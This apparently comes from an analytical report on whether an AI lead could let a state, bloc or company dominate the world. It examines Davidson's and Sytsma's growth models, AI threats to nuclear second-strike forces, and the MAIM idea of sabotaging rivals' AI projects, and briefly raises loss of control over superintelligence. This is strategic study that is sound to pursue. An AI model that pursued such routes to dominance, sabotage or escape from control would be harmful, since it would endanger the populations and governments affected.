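Hyderabad was different partly because the Company could use its power more precisely. Its troops could guard a minister or surround a single camp. An atomic bomb could only destroy a large part of a city, so a threat to use one over the make-up of the Romanian government was hard to believe. An AI leader's power might be closer to the Company's if it could disable one data centre or one ministry's computers and leave everything around them running.

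### What a few famous cases can prove

Hyderabad and Egypt became well-known examples of indirect rule because the stronger party got its way there. Cases chosen for their outcome cannot show how often a lead turns into dominance. Suppose ten rulers accepted a stronger power's troops and three of them lost control of their own governments. A historian who studied only those three could not tell that the other seven had kept control.

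Single cases are much better at disproving general claims than at proving them. Hyderabad disproves the claim that a company needs an overwhelming technological lead to dominate a state. The East India Company had a smaller technological lead over the Nizam than the United States had over the Soviet Union in 1946, yet it got far more from him. The American nuclear monopoly disproves the claim that sole possession of the most powerful weapon guarantees obedience.

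The cases are less informative about causes. The Nizam might have fallen under someone's control after 1795 even if the Company had never offered him troops. Historians can follow his reasoning in his letters, but they can't observe what would have happened without the treaty.

The main gap in these examples is that none includes a great power that lost the ability to refuse. The Nizam and the Sultan were already in danger from their neighbours, and Egypt was bankrupt. Russia and the United States turned down what Britain wanted, and Stalin turned down what Truman wanted. A developer or state leading in AI that tried to dominate China or the United States would be attempting something that neither the Company nor Victorian Britain managed against a state of comparable rank. However, neither had a lead that could accelerate its own growth.

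## Economic models of a leader outgrowing its rivals

None of the leaders in these historical cases had a lead that kept speeding up its own growth, so studying the effects of such a lead requires a model. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether one country could become richer than all the others combined. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asked when an early lead in AI would reinforce itself. An economy many times larger than everyone else's would make several of the checks much harder to use, though neither study shows that a rich enough country could give orders to the rest. The models show fairly clearly what such an economy would require.

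### Why the biggest economy might pull away

Under ordinary growth, a country that is 50 percent larger than its rival stays 50 percent larger if both grow at 3 percent a year. Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. Once AI systems and robots can do all the work, it could build them in place of workers. They would produce more output, which can be used to build more of them, and some would do research, so technology would also improve faster.

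He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time that has passed, and k is a constant that sets the pace. In an economy that follows this equation, the growth rate always equals k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output, neither trades with or copies the other, and k is 1/6000, with t in years. The leader initially grows at 1 percent a year and the follower at about 0.67 percent.

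| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little changes in the first fifty years. The leader's output becomes infinite in year 100, so the equation must fail before then, and Davidson accepts that the limits of technology would eventually constrain growth. If neither bloc can ever produce more than 6,000 units, the leader reaches that ceiling in year 99 and the follower catches up in year 149. The leader produces more than 90 percent of all output for about 47 years, from year 94 to year 141. Several hegemonies on Wallerstein's list lasted about that long.

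Growth would have to become very fast for a leader to outgrow its rivals in this way. A country that is 50 percent larger than its rival, when both grow at 3 percent, is about 14 years ahead on the same path. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival. At present, economies double about every 30 years. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible, but he also says most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the leader's share stays roughly where it started and the argument fails.

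### Trade, and the need for half the world

The most obvious objection is that countries trade. If they trade freely, growth speeds up with the size of the whole trading bloc rather than the size of each country. Under Davidson's equation, if all the countries outside the United States formed one bloc that initially grew 1 percent a year, the American share of world output would fall from about 25 percent to below 5 percent by year 90. If those countries instead split into five separate economies, each with 15 percent of world output, and the United States initially grew 1 percent a year, the American share would be about 93 percent by year 99.

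Combining against the leader would still work, and would be easier than it was against Napoleon, because the rivals would only have to keep trading with one another. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He suggests two ways of getting there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial rise, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would put the United States at about 70 percent. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries to go from about 1 percent in 1500 to about 8 percent in 1900, and it never came near half of world output.

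The other way is for the United States to act with its allies. Davidson puts America's share at about 25 percent, the European Union's at 15, Japan's at 4, Britain's at 3, Canada's at 2 and Australia's at 1.5, for a total of 50.5 percent. If Australia left, the bloc would have 49 percent, and the countries outside it could outgrow those inside. Any member could therefore demand major concessions for staying, at least until AI had increased the bloc's share.

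### Doing without foreign suppliers

A leader with 60 percent of world output might still lack something its economy needs, such as chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have 60 percent of what remained and could still outgrow the others. He thinks its rivals would expect this, so the leader could probably negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss but still let it outgrow them. It could also separate its economy from theirs gradually.

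The example assumes that a break hurts everyone equally. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' fell only to a half, a split of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20, and the leader would lose its majority. The leader could well suffer more than the others if they made the machines that its chip factories depend on.

For an economy that doubles every week, Davidson is right that a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for economic dominance, but slower-growing economies would take longer to recover. In his equation, the time an economy needs to regain two-thirds of its output is 2 divided by its growth rate before it broke with its suppliers. An economy that was growing at 100 percent a year needs two years, and one growing at 1 percent needs 200. The real delays would be shorter, because relearning how to make something is quicker than inventing it. Even so, a leader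 would be unwise to break with its suppliers before its growth had become very fast, and suppliers who wanted to stop it would do better to act early.

### Keeping technology at home

Davidson worries most about the objection that followers can copy whatever the leader sells them. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to ban a great many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer but increase its share of world output.

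Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AI is good at thinking and Germany has the factories, both gain by working together, so American systems would guide German workers in building robots in Germany. Those robots would build more robots there. A single American AI company might take most of the profit, but if several competed for the business, the German firms might keep it. In either case, Germany could tax or seize the factories on its soil.

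Copying helps followers much more if they have good AI themselves. Engineers working at human speed might need a year to understand a machine that the leader had already replaced several times. Followers with AI systems almost as good as the leader's could speed up too, and they would start with a working example.

Davidson can imagine two groups trying to block copying. One is a small faction that has seized power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run it. The other is an alliance of the United States and friendly countries that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, and he sees existing export controls on chips as a first step toward such blocking. He says he doesn't know how hard this would be or how much effort anyone would make.

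### Why members of a winning bloc might worry

If a majority can outgrow a minority, most of that majority can then outgrow the rest of it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the other 25. If this continued, only two people would be left in the leading bloc after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

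Davidson gives several reasons why they might go ahead anyway. Some might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, and AI might help them make promises they can't break. He finds two others more convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, and a single country's government can stop half its economy from splitting off.

The American bloc he describes would rely heavily on ideology to hold it together. The United States would have 25 of the bloc's 50.5 points, almost exactly half. With a little more growth, it could outgrow its partners and would no longer need them to form a majority against the rest of the world. Its allies would give up the option of joining the other side in exchange for an American promise to keep sharing.

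Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output, accepted some short-term losses, and was united enough to stop its technology from spreading. He isn't confident that any country or bloc would meet the last condition.

### Making the lead permanent in space

Once technology stopped improving, rivals would catch up even with a leader that had outgrown them all. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming unowned resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the energy and materials in the rest of the solar system, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

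Expanding into space would not necessarily make a country dominant. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the solar system, unless the first to arrive could keep the others out, which Davidson leaves open. He also notes that other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected to lose everything, although the leader might promise to respect their sovereignty. If it kept that promise, they would remain independent on Earth while the leader owned nearly all the rest of the solar system.

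### Could a company do it?

Davidson also considers a single AI company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then have nearly all the world's capacity for intellectual work but almost none of its factories, vehicles or power stations, and it would need more of those than everyone else combined.

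An AI company couldn't outgrow the rest of the world just by buying machines. By one estimate, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so spending even $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would make little difference. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of them and has nine months before a competitor develops equally good AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

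| Capital doubles every | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have to keep its monopoly for nearly nine years. In a later note he said he should have started counting only after an intelligence explosion in software had ended. By then the company's AI would be much better at designing robots, so he now thinks very fast doubling is more plausible. He still thinks the whole scenario is unlikely.

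A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse any sale that helps its rivals, whereas a government has to stop thousands of firms from making such sales. But the company needs other firms' equipment at the start, and a supplier such as ASML might demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months for the second-best AI company to make an offer. The government would also have plenty of time to notice a company building factories on that scale, and strong military reasons to take them over.

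*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI (2026)* supports Davidson's view that AI alone would not be enough. In its model, physical capital becomes the bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential, and the income of AI companies shrinks towards zero relative to that of people who own physical capital. If that's right, a company that sold excellent advice to other companies' factories would make the factory owners rich. Data centres are also physical capital, so a company that owned most of the world's chips would be in a better position than one that owned only software.

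### Sytsma's four gaps

Davidson's equation has one number for each economy. Sytsma compares two blocs and tracks four gaps that could keep the leader ahead: quality of technology, deployment of AI, AI hardware, and other capital. He assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people remain in control of it.

He measures each gap as a logarithm. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

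income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

and three more equations describe how the gaps change each year, once any temporary head start has faded:

- change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortage
- change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

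The three λ terms describe how a gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes, because followers copy and catch up. With a λx of −0.14, half the technology gap closes in about five years. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster.

The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology gets wider use (ρ). Extra income pays for extra hardware (μ). A bloc can't run more AI than its hardware allows, so if its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware, the shortage holds it back (τ). The capital gap either adjusts to the income gap at once or follows it slowly. Slow adjustment delays the leader but can't by itself stop the other gaps from widening.

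### When a lead feeds on itself

With plentiful hardware and no intelligence explosion, the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. The right side measures how quickly each gap would close by itself. The leader can therefore pull away from followers who constantly copy it, as long as using AI improves the technology faster than copying spreads it.

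Sytsma gives values for several illustrative cases. The time it takes the gaps to double or halve follows from his equations.

| Case | βρ | λxλz | With plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Gaps double about every year |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Gaps halve about every 4 years |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Gaps double about every 5 years |

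Because the gaps are logarithms, one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold lead, and the next turns it into a sixteenfold one.

The "stable gap" case is stable only because hardware is scarce. When hardware is scarce, the gaps widen if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). In the stable case, βμ is 0.01 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gaps shrink, though they take about thirty years to halve. In the flywheel case, the values are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gaps still widen, but they double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

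A shortage of chips slows a leader down, sometimes enough to preserve the balance. But a richer leader can buy more of the available hardware, use it to improve its AI, and become richer still. The shortage then hurts the follower more than the leader. Withholding inputs is therefore a weaker check than it looks, unless suppliers refuse to sell to the leader at any price.

### What 4,000 simulations found

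Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed each run for twenty years. He counted how often the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's. To reach that ratio from an equal start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all twenty years.

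| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The results for 6- and 12-month head starts fall between or very close to these extremes. A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but barely changes how often the gaps close. If the feedback is too weak, a two-year lead fades as a three-month one does.

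Nearly four-fifths of the runs count as diverging. But in those where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years, which many governments would not consider a defeat.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the leader got there by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in just two through the flywheel of technology and deployment alone. Flywheels usually ran into a hardware shortage early. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

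### Stepping in at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, restricts its hardware and makes it harder to reinvest. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchases. He tested both policies only on runs in which the gap had reached a hundredfold without a response.

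| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

A follower that can really deny the leader hardware and research inputs has a good chance of success even at this late stage if there is no intelligence explosion. If there is one, denial mostly fails, and even strong denial delays the outcome by little more than a year. Strong denial that begins early enough, however, avoids about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosion cases.

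Sytsma's results give mixed support to his conclusion that timing matters more than force. Without an explosion, going from weak to strong denial raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent, while starting strong denial earlier makes little difference. Those percentages come from only about eighty runs.

The policies do badly in explosion cases largely because Sytsma made them so weak. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can turn self-reinforcing progress into ordinary catch-up only if λx started below 0.06. That covers 12 percent of the positive values he allowed. For medium and weak denial, the figures are 8 and 4 percent. These shares are very close to the success rates in the table. A follower that could shut down most of the leader's data centres might do far better, but Sytsma didn't test anything so drastic.

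It is also unclear how a follower could carry out a denial policy. If the follower were China, it would have to stop the United States from getting hardware whose main suppliers are in countries friendly to Washington. If the follower were a group that included Taiwan and the Netherlands, denial would be much easier. Whether denial is feasible therefore depends heavily on which side the suppliers are on, which a two-bloc model treats as fixed.

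### How much rests on one assumption

Sytsma samples λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. Positive values mean that progress is self-reinforcing, so this assumption is built into about 62.5 percent of the runs from the start. That choice of range partly explains why about half of all runs reach a hundredfold gap.

His counts let readers roughly undo it. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5 percent) did. Readers can combine these figures with their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is.

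| Chance of self-reinforcing progress | Chance of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

This leaves his other ranges unchanged, so these aren't forecasts either. But they show that someone who doubts an intelligence explosion can accept the whole model and still think extreme divergence improbable.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful because it treats a fixed yearly increase in the technology gap as a proportional growth rate. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. He then supposes that half of software progress counts towards general technology and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader, so the gap widens by about 0.5 a year. In the model, however,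 λx multiplies the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 gives that rate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as its rivals'. The gap widens faster than the estimate justifies when the lead is larger than this, and more slowly when it is smaller.

Over twenty years the error becomes enormous. If the leader's technology starts out 65 percent better and λx is 0.5, it ends up better by a factor with more than four thousand digits, even without the other feedbacks. Sytsma says that the model can't give precise forecasts, and that gaps would level off at some very large size if copying became easier as the gaps grew. Even so, this error may be why some of the runs count as hundredfold gaps.

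The assumption that AI can replace all human labour matters less. Sytsma also worked out a version in which people remain partly necessary. In that version, an advantage in deployment adds less to income while AI does only a modest share of the work, but the model returns to its original behaviour as AI's share grows. A continuing need for people could therefore delay the divergence without preventing it.

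### Models that reach different answers

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* traces the differences among economists' growth forecasts for advanced AI to their assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly it spreads and whether research speeds itself up. It also says that automated AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions. That is a reason to give positive values of λx less weight than they have in Sytsma's range.

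Deployment can favour a country without the best technology. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness (2025)* simulates the United States and China under different assumptions about what AI does. The United States keeps a steady lead when AI is a tool that helps people work. When AI systems produce things independently, growth depends more on how many of them a country has and how capable they are, and China shows a strong potential to catch up. This result presumably depends on how fast the simulation allows each country's AI workforce to grow, but it suggests that Sytsma's flywheel could help a follower that was better at putting AI to use. Sytsma also says that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can build infrastructure quickly.

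Another recent model, in *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)*, distinguishes two meanings of "a year behind". Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower with a calendar lag of twelve months might catch up in four if it could copy most of what it lacked, or need two years if it had far fewer chips. Catch-up time better indicates whether a lead could survive an embargo or an act of sabotage.

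The main version of that model explicitly assumes that the contest ends when one country reaches the final milestone. This leaves out the hardest part of the question of dominance, which is whether the leader can stop a follower that might otherwise reach the same milestone a few months later.

### What a hundredfold gap would not settle

These are models of production, so they cover some of the six checks much better than others.

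| Check | Davidson | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The most serious obstacle, unless a government blocks it | Closes gaps at a constant rate, unless self-reinforcing progress outweighs it |
| Combining | Works if the others trade together and have over half of world output | Left out, because there are only two blocs |
| Withholding inputs | Costs the leader output for a time | Works through hardware shortages and denial |
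| Espionage and sabotage | Theft counts as copying, and rivals do not sabotage a leading country | No separate treatment |
| Armed retaliation | Deliberately set aside | Left out |
| Host state's authority | A company must avoid it throughout | Left out |

Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, which probably makes its leader look stronger than a real one would be. A third country could sell chips to the follower, or lend it money when the gap began to widen. But it could also help the leader, as the Nizam helped the East India Company against Mysore, so adding more countries to the model would not always restore the balance.

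Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage is not "a claim about coercive dominance". A poor country may be unable to compete with a rich one but still able to refuse its demands. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

Wealth would help a leader win some demands more than others. The leader could outbid everyone for chips, pay neutral countries to stay neutral and offer a rival's best engineers enormous salaries. Without threatening anyone, it might then prevent other countries from building advanced AI. A determined government could still forbid its engineers to leave and make do with its own slower chips.

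The follower also has a reason to use force first. In the example with 60 and 40 units, the leader has two-thirds of all output in year 50 and 98 percent in year 99. A follower that understood the equation would know that its relative position would only get worse, at least until the leader's growth stopped. Davidson describes outgrowing the world as a route to dominance that requires no aggression, but the countries being outgrown might use force before the leader becomes dominant.

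## Strategic analyses and exercises on nuclear retaliation and sabotage

A country that expects a rival to outgrow it can rely on its nuclear weapons to make the rival's demands too dangerous to enforce, or it can sabotage the rival's AI project before the lead becomes decisive. Strategists disagree about whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear retaliation and whether governments would dare to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival.

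### What nuclear retaliation protects

A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. This depends less on how many weapons it owns than on whether enough of them would survive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain how states ensure this. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also have missiles that move around on large trucks.

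The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that when a state has a second-strike capability, the outcome of a confrontation depends at least as much on how much each government cares about the dispute as on the size of its forces. North Korea no longer needs a powerful ally to keep out a determined invader, as it would have before it had nuclear weapons. A stronger state can still threaten it, but if North Korea cares enough about the dispute, it can raise the risk of nuclear war until the stronger state backs down.

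Nuclear deterrence protects some interests better than others. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a Russian nuclear strike. They conclude that if nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to intervene elsewhere.

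*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. One of its examples is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon would reply that nuclear weapons can already do that kind of damage, and that the victim could still respond with a nuclear threat.

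Whether rivals would risk nuclear war over a ban on training large AI models depends on how they see the ban. A government might treat it almost like an invasion if it expected the ban to leave the country permanently helpless, but it would not risk its cities over what it saw as a trade restriction. The AI leader could encourage rivals to see the ban as a trade restriction by offering them cheap access to its own models, but it would have to guess how much risk they would accept.

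### What a leader would have to find, block or shoot down

To avoid guessing whether its rivals would retaliate, a leader would have to eliminate their second-strike capability. Lalwani describes three ways to do this: destroy all their nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever they launch.

| Obstacle | How AI might help the attacker | How the defender might respond |
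|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones | Use decoys and jamming, and patrol in protected home waters |
| Mobile missiles | Follow the trucks with near-constant satellite coverage | Keep moving, hide in tunnels and deploy decoys |
| Command systems | Break into the networks that carry orders, or confuse early-warning systems | Disconnect systems from outside networks and let more people order a launch |
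| Missiles in flight | Build and guide huge numbers of interceptors | Add decoys, use missiles that change course, or find another means of delivery |

Submarines are probably the hardest of these to find. They have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. But Winter-Levy says the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. He thinks there could be similar periods in the future. He also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

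Attacking command systems leaves the weapons intact. Fearon notes that the attacker would have to destroy them, or overthrow the government, before anyone restored communications. The attack could also set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Russia reportedly still has a Soviet system called Perimeter, which passes launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to build such systems if AI seems likely to disarm them, though this would make an accidental launch more likely.

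### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten (0.95^10). At 99 percent each, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor might be enough to make the attack a disaster.

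The outcomes might not be independent. If one tracking system is used to find all ten submarines, all are lost when it works and all survive when it doesn't. At the other extreme, failures might never coincide, so that at most one submarine survives any attack.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All ten destroyed, if failures never coincide | If failures are independent | If failures always coincide |
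|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Correlated failures thus improve the leader's chance of destroying every submarine, even though no single submarine is easier to destroy. They also make failure much worse. At 95 percent, an average of half a submarine survives in every column, but in the last column this average comes from a one-in-twenty chance that all ten survive. Failures in an attack run by AI would probably be correlated, since the same software would interpret all the data, and a decoy that fooled it once could fool it everywhere.

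A similar calculation applies to missile defence. If a single submarine fires 200 warheads and the defence has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, it has only about a 13 percent chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 percent per warhead, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Combining missile defence with attacks on the submarines works much better. If the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that any warhead lands is about 2 percent. But if one flaw disabled both the tracking and the defence, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

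How good the odds must be depends on what the leader stands to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the upfront cost. Ignoring I, success has to be worth at least 67 percent of D when π is 60 percent, 11 percent of D when π is 90 percent, and 1 percent of D when π is 99 percent. Few prizes are worth even a ninth of the damage from losing several large cities. A leader might still use the threat of a strike to extract concessions, but its rivals would have to believe that it trusted its own estimate of π.

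### Could cheaper engineering tip the contest?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that an AI lead could defeat deterrence. Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a defender with a similar budget can't keep up with the attacker, even if its interceptors work. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

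A tenfold cut might not be enough, though. Pimpale's example is an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The leader would then need to be richer than its rivals as well as better at engineering, which it might be if its economy had outgrown theirs.

Pimpale's evidence on costs also doesn't support a tenfold cut. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI made both free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. He expects some savings there, because many components cost far more than their materials. For example, the devices that satellites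 use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, but their parts may cost only a few thousand.

Fearon has a different objection, which would hold even if hardware became cheaper. A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to work the first time, against an enemy trying to prevent it, and nobody can rehearse it realistically. He doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success for its owner. Better AI might also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks AI could make military deception more effective and so help deterrence survive.

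These replies are much weaker if the defender has no time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. During an intelligence explosion, the leader might develop several generations of sensors in that time. But decoys and disconnected networks can be set up much faster than new submarines can be built, and the leader would also need time to build and launch its satellites. Lalwani agrees that very fast progress could change the outlook for deterrence.

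On these arguments, an AI lead seems more likely to shake a rival's confidence in its second-strike forces than to let the leader reliably destroy them. Shaken confidence would still be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis. They might launch on warning, before confirming that a warhead had landed. If rivals behaved like this, making demands of them would be riskier for the leader, even if it could probably disarm them.

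### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would act much earlier, before anyone had superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

1. A state starts a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rivals find out, probably through espionage. They expect to lose either way, because the state might use the system against them or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
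3. The rivals threaten to disable the project. They could secretly interfere with its training runs, and in the extreme case destroy its data centres.
4. Every state expects this response, so none makes a serious attempt to dominate.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

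If MAIM worked, it would stop any state from dominating. But rivals have to carry out its threat of sabotage early, unlike the threat of nuclear retaliation. Pimpale thinks sabotage would come too late if the leader had already trained sufficiently capable systems. It might also only delay the leader, and rivals would then have to be able to repeat it.

The rivals may not know when to act. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that a bomb had been tested. The Modern War Institute essay says that no comparable signal is likely to mark the arrival of superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be too big to keep secret. That is a good argument if superintelligence needs new data centres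 and power stations, but not if the decisive progress comes from better software on computers that are already running.

Rivals also have to decide what they will not tolerate. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that an explicit limit makes a threat more believable but lets an opponent do anything short of it. If China threatened to attack any American company that let AI run its research without people, a company could give AI nearly all the work and keep a few employees to approve the results. A vaguer threat might make the company more cautious but might also leave American officials unsure whether Beijing was serious.

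Escalation is the hardest problem, because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. According to Mueller, an attacker may be able to hide a small cyberattack, but attacks that are easy to hide often do limited damage. Missile strikes that crippled the American AI industry would be obvious and could start a major war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the stages of escalation in advance and move data centres away from civilians. But a government losing the race might decide it had little time for gradual pressure.

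A threat to respond in kind might not deter a state that is behind in AI. Mueller and two colleagues have suggested that such a state might happily lose its own AI industry in exchange for destroying the leader's. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe the threat. China might also not want to attack. Mueller says it could let the Americans go first, copy what they did, and try to use the technology better.

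MAIM could even help end the balance. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage. If its data centres were better protected than theirs, it could disable their projects whenever they came close to catching up, as Arden did in the invented case. Sabotage therefore supports the balance only while the followers can use it as effectively as the leader.

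### Why racing could invite an attack

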